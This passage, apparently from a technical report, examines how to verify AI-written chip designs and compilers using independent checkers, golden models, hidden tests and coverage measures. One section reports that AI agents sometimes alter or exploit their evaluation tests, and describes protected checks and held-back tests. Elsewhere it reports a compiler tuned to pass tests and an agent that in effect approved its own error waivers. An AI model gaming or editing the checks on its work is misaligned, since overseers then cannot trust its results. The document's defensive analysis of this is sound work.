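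Taking the checker from a different vendor, as is usually advised, may do little to reduce the false claims that both maker and checker accept. Gorbett and colleagues tested a version of this advice on 15 open models from five families, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity to identify which claims it treated as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share also depends on each model's accuracy, and a checker from another family may be less accurate. These results suggest that a team should give a checker's accuracy priority over its family.

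Adding more checkers runs into the same limit. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent judges a panel of k correlated ones is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. For nine AI judges it was 0.391, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. By the same formula, a hundred such judges would be equivalent to about 2.5. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

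Models' errors also overlap in other fields. When several models got a question about Colombian law wrong, 87% of them on average picked the same wrong answer, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026). A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average error correlation of 0.77, while the typical figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

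Better models may not stop the checker from sharing the maker's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors correlate more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. One possible explanation is that accurate models get only the hard or misleading questions wrong, which mislead every model. The correlation would still be a problem for chip sign-off, because the hard cases are the ones that need a second opinion.

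### AI reviewers of RTL

Legal questions and forecasts are very different from chip design. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested AI reviewers on a task a design team would want them to do. The benchmark has 114 pairs of small circuit modules, each pair written to the same specification, with one module correct and the other buggy. The reviewer sees one module at a time, without a simulator, and has to call it correct or buggy, or abstain. Language models produced 97 of the bugs while trying to write working code, and engineers planted the other 17. Simulation confirmed every label.

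Mahmud ran 12 models from four providers. Together they rejected correct modules 325 times and missed bugs 59 times, out of 1,368 chances for each. One weak model, Llama 3.3 70B, accounted for 30 of the misses. Each of the other 11 models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but their false rejection rates ranged from 2% to 59%.

Models rejected correct code for three recurring reasons. They misapplied Verilog's rules, invented requirements that weren't in the specification, such as a particular style of reset, or objected to legal constructs from a newer dialect of the language. An engineer can deal with one of these complaints in a few minutes, but several hundred could take days.

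Take 1,000 modules, of which 5% are faulty. That makes 50 faulty modules and 950 correct ones. Applying three of the measured error rates gives roughly these results:

| Reviewer | Bugs missed | False alarms | All alarms | Share of alarms that are real bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 17 | 65 | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 558 | 607 | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 392 | 429 | 9% |

If each alarm takes an engineer half an hour to check, Claude Haiku 5.5 creates about 32 hours of work and GPT-4.1 about 300. GPT-4.1 misses fewer bugs, but in practice more would probably get through, because engineers stop reading alarms carefully after the first hundred false ones. Llama 3.3 70B does far worse than Claude Haiku 5.5 on both measures. It would pass 13 faulty modules and raise hundreds of false alarms.

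Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 4 of 114 bugs, but with a sample this small, its true miss rate could be anywhere from 1% to 9%. The modules were also short, at 6 to 134 lines, and most came from a public benchmark that may have been in the models' training data.

Asking the same model again, the easiest way to get a second opinion, did not improve accuracy. Mahmud took five answers per module from each of three models, with some randomness in the sampling, and used the majority. Accuracy stayed the same or fell by up to 1.3 percentage points. All five answers were identical on 93% to 94% of the modules, and GPT-5.4 gave the same wrong answer all five times on 28 of the 228 modules. Voting can cancel random errors, but these errors came from what the model had learned about Verilog, so they recurred in all five answers.

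Combining different models worked a little better. The best group of three reached 98.2% accuracy, against 97.4% for the best single model, but Mahmud picked that group after seeing the results. A fairer selection procedure gave no gain. A more practical use for a second model is to decide what needs further checking. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 219 of the 228 modules and were right on 217 of those. A team could send the other nine to simulation.

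Changing the format of the answer had a bigger effect. In the standard format, a model gave its verdict before its reasons. When Mahmud reversed the order and asked for a step-by-step trace of the circuit, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%, but its miss rate also rose, from 1.8% to 8.8%. Its low miss rate in the standard format had come partly from rejecting nearly everything. For Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the new format reduced false rejections without increasing misses.

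A model can correctly reject a design for the wrong reason. Mahmud audited the explanations for all 1,309 bugs that the models caught, and 94% named the real defect. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explained only 41%. AI judges did most of the auditing, and they favored explanations from their own model family by up to 9 percentage points. This bias is a reason not to let a model grade work from its own family, whether or not models in the same family tend to make the same errors.

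The source of the test bugs also affects the results. Benchmark builders usually create bugs by making one small change to correct code, such as swapping an operator. On 42 designs for which Mahmud had both kinds, the models missed 28 of 504 real bugs and only 9 of 504 artificial ones. Mahmud suggests that an artificial bug is one odd token in otherwise correct code, while a model's own bug sits in code that the model generated to look right. A team that tests its AI reviewer with planted bugs will therefore probably overrate it.

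Even the simulation labels needed checking. Mahmud found that in six of the initial 120 pairs, the "buggy" module had correct logic and had failed only because of simulator quirks. Mahmud removed these six pairs, which had accounted for half of all the apparent misses.

The benchmark doesn't measure how often a model misses bugs that it or a closely related model wrote, which is the case that should worry a sign-off team most. The AI-made bugs came from Qwen models, and none of the 12 reviewers is a Qwen model. The work on correlated errors suggests that the miss rate would be higher in that case.

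### An AI-written testbench that caught a real bug

There is also evidence that an AI checker can find problems that people miss. In *An Agentic Python Framework for LLM-Driven UVM Testbench Synthesis*, Kumar (2026) had a language model write a testbench for a bus bridge, a block that passes transfers from a fast on-chip bus to a simpler, slower one. For comparison, an expert wrote one by hand, and a template-based generator produced another.

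The bridge had a bug that could make it send the same transfer twice. This could happen when two single transfers arrived back to back while the device on the slow side was making the bridge wait. The sender received no error, and the duplicate corrupted the state of the receiving device. Both comparison testbenches missed the bug. The AI-written scoreboard detected it by counting transfers on each side of the bridge and finding that one had gone in and two had come out.

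This looks like an example of independence of method. The template generator made a separate checker for each bus, and each bus on its own was behaving legally. Comparing the two counts requires no assumptions about how the bridge should work internally, so a misunderstanding of the bridge's design is unlikely to make the comparison wrong.

The model had help, though, because the framework's input file listed back-to-back transfers with a waiting device as a case the tests had to cover, while the expert's testbench had no coverage item for that combination. People also corrected 97 of the 4,623 lines in the generated testbench. Versions of the framework that scored low on Kumar's quality measure didn't find the bug. This is one bug in one design, and the expert's testbench was written for the study. The result suggests that a model can write a check an expert didn't think of, but someone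 still has to give it a good list of cases.

### Protected checks and held-back tests

The previous sections assume that the maker's errors are honest mistakes. But AI agents sometimes alter or exploit the tests used to evaluate them, and even a checker with excellent judgment is useless if the maker can change its verdict.

Software can enforce independence of authority more strictly than an organization chart can. Wang's acceptance gate denies the agent write access to the official checks. One way to do this is to confine the agent to its own copy of the project. A separate system, with credentials the agent doesn't have, takes the submitted design, adds clean copies of the tests and constraints, and runs the checks on a machine the agent can't reach.

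Protection doesn't stop an agent from writing a design that fits only the tests. If every test of the queue used the same 50 sequences of words, a design could pass by recognizing those sequences and replaying the right answers, without storing anything. To catch this, the team gives the agent some tests to work against and keeps others secret for the final decision. A design that passes the visible tests but fails many of the secret ones probably fits the visible tests better than the specification.

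Each time the agent submits a design and learns whether it passed, it learns a little about the hidden tests, and detailed error messages reveal much more. Repeated submissions also make it more likely that a faulty design will pass by luck. If the hidden tests catch 90% of faulty designs and an agent submits 20 different faulty designs, each with an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A team should therefore limit the number of final submissions, record the failed ones, and replace the hidden tests from time to time. For a block like the queue, replacing the tests takes little effort, because a program can generate new random inputs for every submission and the golden model can supply the expected answers.

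Hidden tests still miss whatever their author overlooked. Keeping them secret prevents copying, but a model that writes both the design and the tests can put the same misreading into both. The person who signs needs to know who or what wrote each test and who was allowed to see it.

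## Comparing the design with a golden model

It is reassuring that the tests for a new processor can often use a golden model that the agent designing it did not write. A processor has to follow a published instruction set, the list of instructions that all compatible processors carry out in the same way. Somebody has usually already written a program that imitates a processor with that instruction set, and a team can use that program as the golden model for any number of designs.

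Much of the recent work with AI agents uses RISC-V, an open instruction set, and a simulator called Spike. Spike runs RISC-V programs on an ordinary computer, one instruction at a time, without modeling any circuit. According to *Sail-RISC-V and Spike for RISC-V Vector* (Schlägl, Ruep and Große, 2026), it has been the de facto golden reference since the early days of RISC-V.

### How the comparison works

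A RISC-V processor keeps its working values in registers, named x0, x1 and so on, and fetches its instructions from numbered addresses in memory. To compare a new design with Spike, a team runs the same program on both. Each time an instruction completes, the testbench records its address, the register it wrote, the value it wrote there, and any data it read from or wrote to memory. The testbench checks this record against Spike's and stops at the first mismatch. One wrong value soon causes others, so 10,000 mismatches may well have a single cause, and the first is usually the closest to it.

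Checking only the program's final answer would miss many bugs, though it would be much easier. Suppose a faulty instruction puts a wrong value in x5, and the program happens to overwrite x5 before reading it. The final answer is correct, and the bug goes unnoticed until another program reads x5 before overwriting it.

lowRISC's *Co-simulation System* documents a thorough version of this method for Ibex, an open-source processor core. Spike advances in lockstep with the design. After each instruction the system checks the address, the register write and the order of data accesses. If an instruction causes an error, such as an illegal operation, Spike must report an error on that same instruction.

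Even this comparison leaves some things unchecked. Spike can't predict when an external interrupt will arrive, so the testbench takes the timing from the design and passes it to Spike. The testbench also copies the values of a few registers that are hard to model, such as the cycle counter, from the design to Spike, so the comparison can't catch errors in those values. Unlike Spike, Ibex fetches some instructions before it is clear whether they will be needed, so the system doesn't check instruction fetches directly. lowRISC warns that one configuration of the system will miss any bug that makes the instruction cache ignore a failed fetch, and uses a separate testbench for the cache.

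A comparison can also pass because it never ran. The testbench in core-v-verif's *CV32E4\* Simulation Testbench and Environment* counts its comparisons and reports an error if the count is zero. This precaution takes little effort, and it matters more when an agent has written the testbench.

### Whether the reference is right

The best references were written independently of the design and have had many users to find their bugs. Spike does well on both counts. It also helps if someone can trace the reference to a precise specification. *Sail RISC-V* specifies the instruction set in a formal language, and software can generate both a simulator and definitions for mathematical proofs from that specification.

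Schlägl and colleagues compared these two references on RISC-V's vector instructions, which apply one operation to many numbers at once. On 85,338 tests made of valid instructions, Spike and the Sail simulator disagreed in 194 cases, or 0.23%. On 76,955 tests that included invalid instructions, they disagreed in 2,868, or 3.73%. In most of those cases the Sail simulator ran an instruction that Spike rejected, or crashed where it should have reported an error. Schlägl and colleagues examined some of the disagreements and confirmed bugs in the Sail simulator, including one where it failed to set a status bit after certain subtractions. Other disagreements arose because the two simulators added floating-point numbers in a different order and rounded differently, which isn't a bug.

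The confirmed bugs were in the reference with the stronger formal basis, apparently because it had been used less. A reference can also lag behind the specification. RISC-V International, which maintains the instruction set, has listed support in the Sail model as a condition for freezing an extension, but RISC-V's *Add Support into the Sail Golden Model* (2023) records a waiver of that condition for a set of floating-point instructions.

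A team that finds a mismatch has to consider that the reference may be wrong. A wrong reference does the most damage when an agent is told to keep editing the design until it matches the reference, because the agent will copy the reference's bug into the design.

### Design Conductor and the jump bug

*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an agent system from the startup Verkor that went from a 219-word requirements document to a finished layout in 12 hours. The document specified a RISC-V processor, named VerCore, with a five-stage pipeline, which works on up to five instructions at once, each at a different stage. It also required the agent to use Spike for a "cycle-by-cycle integration test". Spike doesn't model the design's clock cycles, so the agent built a testbench that compared registers and memory transactions instead.

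The agent had already written a testbench for each module and fixed the modules until they passed. The comparison with Spike then exposed faults in how the modules worked together. In one test program, the instruction at address 0x2008 (the 0x marks a hexadecimal number) is a jump to 0x2020, and the design handled it like this:

1. By the time the processor acted on the jump, it had already fetched the next instruction in line, at 0x200c.
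2. It correctly signaled the jump, and should then have discarded the instruction from 0x200c.
3. It let that instruction finish, which wrote 0x300c to register x5.
4. Spike's record showed that write number 3 should have put 0x3224 in x2, so the comparison failed.

The wrong value, 0x300c, suggests that it came from the stray instruction, which adds the constant 0x1000 to its own address, 0x200c. The agent converted the simulator's record of 403 signals into a table, searched it with Python, and traced the fault to the logic that should clear the pipeline after a jump.

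One of the Python scripts that the agent wrote to find mismatches stops comparing register writes at the end of the shorter of the two lists. If the processor froze after ten correct writes, the script would find no mismatch. This flaw hardly matters in a debugging script, but in the official comparison it would let a processor that freezes pass the test.

Krishna and colleagues say the agent ran many test programs but name only MD5, which computes checksums, and CoreMark, a standard speed benchmark whose score the agent had been told to maximize. They stress that chips need extremely high functional coverage, yet give no coverage figure for VerCore. This is a serious gap, because ordinary compiled programs tend to use common instructions in common patterns, while processor bugs often occur in unusual combinations. In a review, one of the system's subagents did consider a few of these combinations,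 such as a branch arriving during a multiplication, but it reasoned through the cycles instead of simulating them.

A processor can also match Spike perfectly and still be slow. When the requirements didn't limit the average number of clock cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a much slower processor. With the limit in place, the agent added a cycle counter to its testbench and compared the count with the number of instructions in Spike's trace.

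Tom's Hardware, in *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU*, noted that VerCore existed only in simulation and that the researchers expected a production-ready chip to need five to ten human experts. According to Kundu's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch*, Verkor planned to show the processor in July on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. Verkor doesn't appear to have announced a manufactured chip since. The agent used ASAP7, an academic imitation of a 7-nanometer process, so Verkor couldn't send this layout to a factory. Krishna and colleagues therefore overstate the design's readiness when they call the output "tape-out ready".

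### Hsu's three-layer chain

An independent researcher, Hsu, soon attempted something similar on a consumer subscription. *From Natural Language to a 1.55GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7* reports four runs in which Claude models built simple RISC-V processors. Run A produced a processor that finishes each instruction in one clock cycle, and Run B produced one with a five-stage pipeline. The other two runs reused Run B's RTL with a different manufacturing process. Hsu wrote a specification of 50 to 100 lines for each run, and the agent did the remaining work.

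The verification has three layers, all using the same 40 standard test programs:

- Layer 1 compares Run A with Spike by counting the instructions each one executes.
- Layer 2 compares the later designs with Run A, using the sequence of addresses of completed instructions.
- Layer 3 simulates the gates in each finished layout and compares their address sequence with the RTL's. This is weaker than equivalence checking, as Hsu acknowledges.

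Every design passed all 40 tests at every layer that applied to it. But the Layer 1 results support a weaker conclusion than Hsu draws. Spike executed exactly 4,991 more instructions than Run A on each of the 40 tests. Hsu attributes the difference to how Spike communicates with its host computer, and concludes that a constant difference "certifies" that both ran the same sequence of instructions.

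That doesn't follow, because two runs can have the same length and take different routes. If a processor takes the wrong branch and the two branches are equally long, the count doesn't change. The difference can also stay constant when a fault affects all the tests equally. If Run A skipped three instructions in the startup code of every program, the difference would be 4,991 every time instead of 4,988. The constant difference is still some evidence, since many faults would change the count on at least one of 40 programs. But Spike can log every instruction it completes, so comparing the two sequences directly would have been easy and would have given much stronger evidence.

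Layer 2 does compare sequences, but only of addresses. Take a processor that adds when it should subtract:

| Address | Instruction | Correct result | Faulty result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0x100 | Put 7 in x1 | 7 | 7 |
| 0x104 | Put 5 in x2 | 5 | 5 |
| 0x108 | Put x1 − x2 in x3 | 2 | 12 |
| 0x10c | Store x3 in memory | 2 | 12 |
| 0x110 | Jump to 0x200 if x3 isn't zero | Jumps | Jumps |

Both processors complete instructions at the same addresses in the same order, but the faulty one has stored the wrong number. Comparing register values would show a mismatch at the third instruction. Comparing addresses would have caught Design Conductor's jump bug, because the processor completed an instruction it should not have. But it catches a wrong value only if that value later changes the program's path.

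Hsu's choice of tests makes up for some of this. The standard tests check their own results and jump to a failure routine when one is wrong, so a processor that got this subtraction wrong would probably fail the test for subtraction. The tests catch errors only in the values they check, so a stray write to a memory location that no test reads would go unnoticed.

Everything also depends on Run A, which is another AI-made design. The agent wrote the testbenches and the code that compares the traces, so the result "40/40 identical" comes from code the agent wrote to check its own work. There's no sign that the
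program was wrong, but a comparison that read the same file twice would print the same result. A person could write a trace comparison in an afternoon and reuse it for every later design. Another good test is to break the processor on purpose, for example by making it add instead of subtract, and see whether the comparison rejects it.

The model calls for the four runs cost $9.80 at list prices. The paper's text gives the total time as 2 hours 34 minutes, but one of its graphics gives four hours. The reported cost may be somewhat too low. Hsu counts about 2,500 output tokens (the chunks of text in which AI companies measure usage) for Run B, which produced a 742-line module. That would be fewer than four tokens per line. But even 100,000 missing tokens would add only $1.50, so the runs were still cheap. Having a person check the comparison code would probably have cost more than all four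 runs.

### A C compiler checked against GCC

Compilers are another test of the method, because a good reference exists and the code is far too long for one person to read. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at Anthropic in early 2026. Sixteen agents worked in parallel for two weeks and wrote a 100,000-line C compiler in Rust for just under $20,000. It can build a working Linux kernel for three processor families.

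At first the agents worked from ordinary test suites. Each could pick a different failing test, and the compiler eventually passed 99% of most suites. But the kernel is a single large program, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes. To find many faults at once, Carlini used GCC, a mature and widely used compiler, as a known-good reference.

Two correct compilers can translate the same source file into very different machine code, so comparing their output directly wouldn't work. Carlini's harness instead compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the files compiled by the new compiler were presumably fine. If it didn't, the harness switched some of those files to GCC and tried again. Halving the set each time would find one miscompiled file among 1,024 in ten builds. Each agent had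 a different set of files, so each could work on a different bug.

Some files worked separately but failed together, so Carlini also had to search for bad pairs. A pair could fail if, for example, code from one file overwrote a register that only the new compiler's version of the other file relied on.

The reference was good for locating bugs but of little use for certifying that a file was correct. A kernel could work in a short test even if some of its code was compiled wrongly, because a short test never runs much of the kernel's code. The kernel's source is also valid C, so building it doesn't show whether the compiler rejects invalid programs. Schlägl and colleagues found most of their disagreements on invalid input, and a team that tests only with working programs would miss such faults.

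The compiler's own assembler and linker, which turn its output into a runnable program, were still buggy. The compiler couldn't build every project, and its fully optimized code ran less efficiently than GCC's with optimization turned off. New features and fixes often broke things that had worked before. On x86 processors, Linux starts up in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for that stage must fit within 32 kilobytes. The new compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for that stage.

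GCC was therefore both the reference and, for that stage, part of the product, so a kernel that starts successfully doesn't show that the new compiler can build all of it. The simplest precaution is to run the final acceptance test on a machine where the reference isn't installed.

Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler framework, reviewed the source code in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He called the compiler a milestone, but judged that several design choices were aimed at passing tests and that it wouldn't generalize well beyond its test suite. Carlini had similarly concluded that, for agents in general, the verifier must be "nearly perfect" or the agent will solve the wrong problem. A model from early 2026 wrote the compiler. Newer models may well do better, but they will also be better at satisfying whatever test they are given.

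Lattner also believes that the model's training data clearly included the code of GCC and LLVM. The agents had no internet access during the project, but a model that learned to write compilers partly from GCC may repeat GCC's mistakes, and a comparison with GCC would miss them. The same worry applies to processors. Verkor's team acknowledged a suggestion that its agent's models had seen open RISC-V designs in training, but dismissed it as "specious". Such training probably matters less for the comparison with Spike, which would still expose any bug that the agent copied from another processor, unless Spike had the same bug.

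### References that only roughly agree

For most instructions, an instruction set allows only one correct result, so a mismatch usually means something is wrong. Many designs have no such exact answer. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes how an improved version of Verkor's system spent 80 hours building VerTQ, a circuit that speeds up language models by compressing data they keep in memory. Verkor knew of no existing hardware that did the same thing.

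The agent checked VerTQ against reference implementations in Python. To save space, the circuit uses 16-bit floating-point numbers wherever it can, so its results differ slightly from the Python results. In that format, the numbers between 2,048 and 4,096 are spaced two apart. A circuit that starts with 2,048 and adds 1 twice gets 2,048, because each sum rounds back down, while a circuit that adds the two 1s first gets 2,050. A strict comparison of the two would fail even though neither circuit has a bug.

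The usual remedy is to allow a small difference. If the limit is too loose, real bugs pass, and if it's too tight, somebody has to investigate a lot of harmless rounding differences. Each discrepancy in VerTQ needed investigating, and most turned out to be reasonable trade-offs between accuracy and cost. At least one was a real bug. The circuit approximated the exponential function with a polynomial that was too inaccurate for some inputs, and the agent replaced the polynomial with a more accurate one.

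Krishna and colleagues describe the run as fully autonomous, so the agent presumably decided which discrepancies were acceptable, in effect granting waivers for its own design. To keep that authority without inspecting every number, a person could set the permitted error for each output before the work starts and require approval for any larger error.

The test of the whole system was also small. Simulation servers were scarce, so the agent ran all 36 layers of a language model on only 64 tokens of text, though the team would have liked samples of around 32,000. Rounding errors can build up over long sums, so a short test may be a poor guide to how the circuit handles long documents.

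The system's other designs had more reliable references. For an encryption circuit, the agent used an established Python library, the official test cases and about 100,000 random inputs. For a floating-point adder, it used a standard numerical library and 918,000 test cases. In both cases, the reference came from people who knew nothing about the new circuit.

### When an AI writes the reference

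If no reference exists, an AI can write one. *AutoVeriFix* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on small circuit-design exercises, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One model reads the description of a circuit and writes a reference in Python and some test inputs. If the tests run less than 85% of the lines in the reference, the model gets a list of the missed lines and writes more test inputs. Another model then writes the circuit in Verilog, a language for RTL. Whenever the circuit's outputs differ from the reference's, that model gets the differences and tries again.

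The method relies on these models writing much better Python than Verilog. Between 94% and 98.6% of GPT-4's Python references were correct, depending on the set of exercises. On one set of 156 hand-written problems, the method raised GPT-4's chance of producing a correct circuit from 43.5% to 77.2%.

Someone who has to accept the circuits cares more about what share of those that match the reference are still wrong. With the feedback about missed lines, that rate was under 9% on every set for GPT-4 and under 12% for GPT-3.5. Without it, the rate was 22% to 29% for GPT-4 and about 30% for GPT-3.5. On a set of 50 more realistic exercises, the feedback cut the rate for GPT-4 from 28.4% to 7.6%. At 7.6%, a chip assembled from 100 accepted blocks would contain about eight faulty ones. Today's models would surely do better on these exercises, but real blocks are much harder.

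The paper's example shows why the feedback helps so much. The circuit has four states, A to D, and its output is 1 only in state D. The model's first test used the inputs 1, 1, 0, which never reach D, so a circuit with its output permanently wired to 0 would have passed. After the feedback, the model wrote a longer test that reaches D.

The same example also shows how hard it is to write even a simple reference. Here are the first five steps of the longer test, with both outputs read just after each clock edge:

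| Clock edge | Input | New state | Output of the Verilog | Output of the Python reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | B | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | C | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | D | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | C | 0 | 1 |

The Python code reports the output of the state it is leaving, while the Verilog shows the output of the state it has entered. The two agree if the testbench reads the Verilog just before each clock edge, but if it reads just after, a correct circuit fails and the AI model goes on to "repair" it. Tan and colleagues present the Python code as a good model of the circuit, and it is one with the right testbench, but a hardware reference has to specify both the expected outputs and when to compare them.

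A wrong circuit can match the reference because the tests are too weak or because the reference is wrong. Tan and colleagues don't separate these causes. On the 50 harder exercises, 6% of the references and 7.6% of the accepted circuits were wrong, so bad references could account for much of the error among accepted circuits. Adding tests would help only where the tests were too weak.

A misread specification is the worst case, as it was for the full queue. Suppose a timer's specification reads "raise the alarm after four idle cycles", and its author meant the fifth cycle. An AI model that takes it to mean the fourth will write both a reference and a circuit that raise the alarm in the fourth cycle. The two will agree on every test, even though the alarm is always one cycle early.

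AutoVeriFix gives the two jobs to separate models, but both work from the same description, and different models often misread things in the same way. The best protection is evidence from someone who knows what the specification was supposed to mean. When the US standards agency NIST published its encryption standard, it included worked examples with inputs and correct outputs. Verkor's agent ran these along with other official test cases. Whoever writes an ordinary specification can do the same on a small scale. For the timer, one line such as "Idle in cycles 1 to 4, alarm in cycle 5" is enough. A reference that raises the alarm in cycle 4 fails that example before anyone compares a circuit with it.

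## Setting coverage targets and reading them

A golden model can expose a bug only if a test triggers that bug. A team therefore sets a coverage target, such as the 90% and 100% in OpenTitan's later stages, and adds tests until it meets the target. The person who signs off then sees a percentage and can easily infer too much from it.

### Full coverage of a faulty adder

Take a circuit that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 15 and caps the result at 15. Audio hardware often caps sums like this, because a sum that overflows would otherwise wrap around to a small number and distort the sound. Suppose the designer writes:

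```
sum = a + b
if (sum > 16)
    y = 15
else
    y = sum
```

The circuit should compare the sum with 15. When the sum is 16, the circuit doesn't apply the cap, and y comes out as 0 because it has only four bits.

Tools can calculate several kinds of code coverage for this circuit:

- Line coverage is the share of executable lines that have run.
- Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that have occurred. The "if" has two, yes and no.
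- Toggle coverage is the share of individual bits that have switched both from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0.

Four tests, run in this order, reach 100% on all of them:

| a | b | sum | y | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 15 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit gives the wrong answer for 8 + 8, but these tests don't catch it. They run every line, take both branches of the "if", and switch every bit of a, b, sum and y on and off. The circuit answers every test correctly, so even a perfect scoreboard would report no failures.

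Functional coverage can do better, depending on who wrote the list. Suppose the list has five items: a sum of 0, a sum from 1 to 14, exactly 15, exactly 16, and 17 or more. The four tests reach three of these, or 60%. To reach exactly 16, the team has to try something like 8 + 8, and the scoreboard catches the bug. With a less careful list of just two items, "capped" and "not capped", the same four tests would already reach 100%.

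The measures can also give very different results for the same tests. In *AgentDV*, Goli, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write tests for a small encryption block. The tests reached 93% of the branches but only 37% of the lines. They read and wrote the block's control registers but didn't run the full sequence of loading a key and a message, starting the engine and collecting the result. A team whose target was 90% branch coverage would have accepted these tests, even though they hardly exercised the encryption.

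### What a clean run of random tests shows

A team could instead feed the adder random numbers. Of the 256 possible pairs of inputs, 15 add up to 16, so each random test has about a 5.9% chance of finding the bug. Fifty random tests would all miss it about 5% of the time.

The same arithmetic gives a limit on what passing tests can show. If each test fails with probability p, independently of the others, then n tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% and solving for p gives

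p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After n independent random tests without a failure, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

*Independent Data-Integrity Verification for LLM-Driven Functional Coverage Closure in Hardware Design* (Vedantam, 2026) tested a queue with random traffic in rounds of 12, 100 and 1,000 seeds (starting numbers for a random generator). No round produced a scoreboard failure. Taken separately, the rounds give upper bounds on the failure rate of about 22%, 3% and 0.3% of seeds. A bound of one in a billion would have required about three billion runs without a failure.

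The bound holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. Suppose the adder took 32-bit numbers and had the same off-by-one bug. About one random pair in 4.3 billion would trigger it, so a million random tests would almost certainly pass, and the bound of three in a million would be true. But two signals at exactly half of full scale add up to the sum that fails, so the chip will fail often if a customer's software regularly mixes such signals. The division bug in Intel's Pentium processor also affected only a tiny share of possible inputs.

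The bound also covers only the failures that the testbench can detect, which is often a bigger limitation.

### Bugs that passed every test in OpenTitan

Running 8 + 8 on the adder helps only if the testbench compares the output with 15. If it only checks that some output appeared, or if the golden model also wrongly gives 16, the test passes and the coverage tool still counts the item as covered.

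Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues (2026), in *Verify the Verifier*, measured how much this matters in a mature project. They define a scoreboard escape as a bug that passes the full regression even though the design violates its specification. They took four OpenTitan blocks with the project's own testbenches and had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, insert 564 single-line bugs.

Of these, 241 passed every test. The team then removed duplicates, changes that a formal tool proved harmless or couldn't decide, changes that the tests never exercised, and a few that it couldn't process, which left 68. In each of these, the altered module's output differed from the original's at some point during the tests, but the scoreboard still reported a pass.

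The pulse-width modulator shows how this can happen. It switches a signal on and off at a steady rate, for example to dim a light. Software sets the length of each cycle, called the period, and the share of it that the signal is on. The scoreboard predicts each pulse but silently discards any pulse whose period differs from the prediction. If a bug shortens the period from 100 clock cycles to 90, the scoreboard discards the pulses that would reveal it. It also skips signals that are always on or always off, and it never measures the delay that software can set between channels.

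The other three scoreboards had gaps too:

| Block | What the scoreboard leaves unchecked | Candidate escapes | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse-width modulator | Wrong periods, delays, signals always on or off | 24 | 15 |
| Pattern generator | Timing of the output clock, idle levels | 16 | 8 |
| Serial bus controller | Timing of the signal that selects a device | 16 | 14 |
| Random number generator | Most alerts | 12 | 4 |

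To find the escapes, Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues reran selected passing tests and recorded every signal in the module. They compressed the recordings and gave them to Claude Opus 5.5 along with OpenTitan's documentation, but not the RTL. They asked the model which behaviors contradicted the documentation. They argue that asking whether the behavior was legal would encourage the model to look for a reading of the documentation that excused it.

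The model flagged the effect of the inserted bug in 55 of the 68 cases. It then wrote assertions based on what it had flagged, this time with a short excerpt of the RTL to get the signal names right. An assertion counted only if a formal tool found a violation on the buggy design, proved the assertion on the original, and showed that the situation the assertion describes can occur. These checks confirmed 41 escapes. For 36 of them, the model also wrote a test in which the assertion failed while OpenTitan's scoreboard reported a pass.

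The recordings made most of the difference. When the model wrote assertions from only the documentation and signal declarations, it caught 11 of the 68 bugs. Several of the 13 bugs it missed with the recordings had removed a behavior, such as an alert that should have gone off, and a missing event is harder to notice in a recording.

Writing the assertions was the weak point. Of 167 assertions, 71 counted and 86 were false positives because they also failed on the original design. Some of the false positives required tighter timing than the design was meant to have, but most matched documentation that the original code contradicted. For example, according to the pattern generator's documentation, disabling a channel is equivalent to resetting it, but the code keeps the channel running if software disables it before the pattern finishes. This contradiction accounted for all 31 false positives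 in that block.

When the model examined recordings of the four original designs, with no inserted bugs, it reported nine anomalies. All nine were real contradictions between the documentation and the code, six of them from the pattern generator. "False positive" is therefore a slightly misleading name for many of the 86 assertions. Software engineers write drivers from the documentation, so someone has to decide whether the documentation or the code is wrong.

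This method would be harder to use on a real project, which has no bug-free original for sorting good assertions from bad ones. An engineer would have to review up to 157 failing assertions, more than half of them wrong or due to a known contradiction. The 68 escapes may also overstate the gaps, because Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues ran each test with one seed, fewer than OpenTitan uses, and some of the 27 unconfirmed changes may not violate any written requirement. The blind spots are still real, since anyone can find them by reading the scoreboards. Each run took about ten minutes, so the method is worth trying for a team with a passing regression.

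### Tests from a shared chip program

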